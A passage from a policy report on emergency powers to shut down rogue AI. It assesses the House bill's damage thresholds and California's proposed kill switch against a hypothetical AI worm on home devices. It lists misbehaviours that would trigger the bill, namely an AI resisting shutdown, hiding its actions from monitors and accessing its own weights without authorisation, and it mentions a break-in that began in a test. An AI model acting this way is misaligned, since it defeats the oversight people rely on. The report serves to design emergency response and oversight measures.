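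One of the bill's triggers is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A similar trigger would come far too late for the worm on home devices. If each infected device caused 50 cents of damage per day, the total would reach $100 million only when the worm held about 46 million devices, roughly 17 days after it reached one million. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses an even higher threshold for a catastrophe, dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

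The bill's other triggers could apply earlier. They include interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitoring system, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. But they exclude structured testing, so it's debatable whether the bill would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so an order couldn't stop copies on stolen machines.

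California's plan would give the state a similar power but is less specific about when to use it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. These are recommendations for legislation, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December.

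The plan would cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A worm that doubles every three days would grow by about 60% in 48 hours, but 32-fold in 15 days, which is also the deadline in the House bill.

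Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that California's "emergency" depends on judgement, not measurement. It makes the same criticism of the phrase "serious and immediate danger" in an outline of the SAFE AI Act that three members of Congress released in November. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly found no clear thresholds in companies' own plans for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

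Other governments differ on whether they want such powers or plans. Hale (2026) reported in September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025 and has guidelines that set out severity levels and a four-phase response, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

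A better trigger for acting against a worm would use numbers defenders can measure before the damage is large. For example, a government could agree with internet providers that they will start quarantining homes if estimated new infections exceed removals for three days in a row, and block direct connections between homes if that continues for another week. The agreement should name the official who confirms the numbers and a deputy, and set a date when the restrictions end unless somebody renews them.
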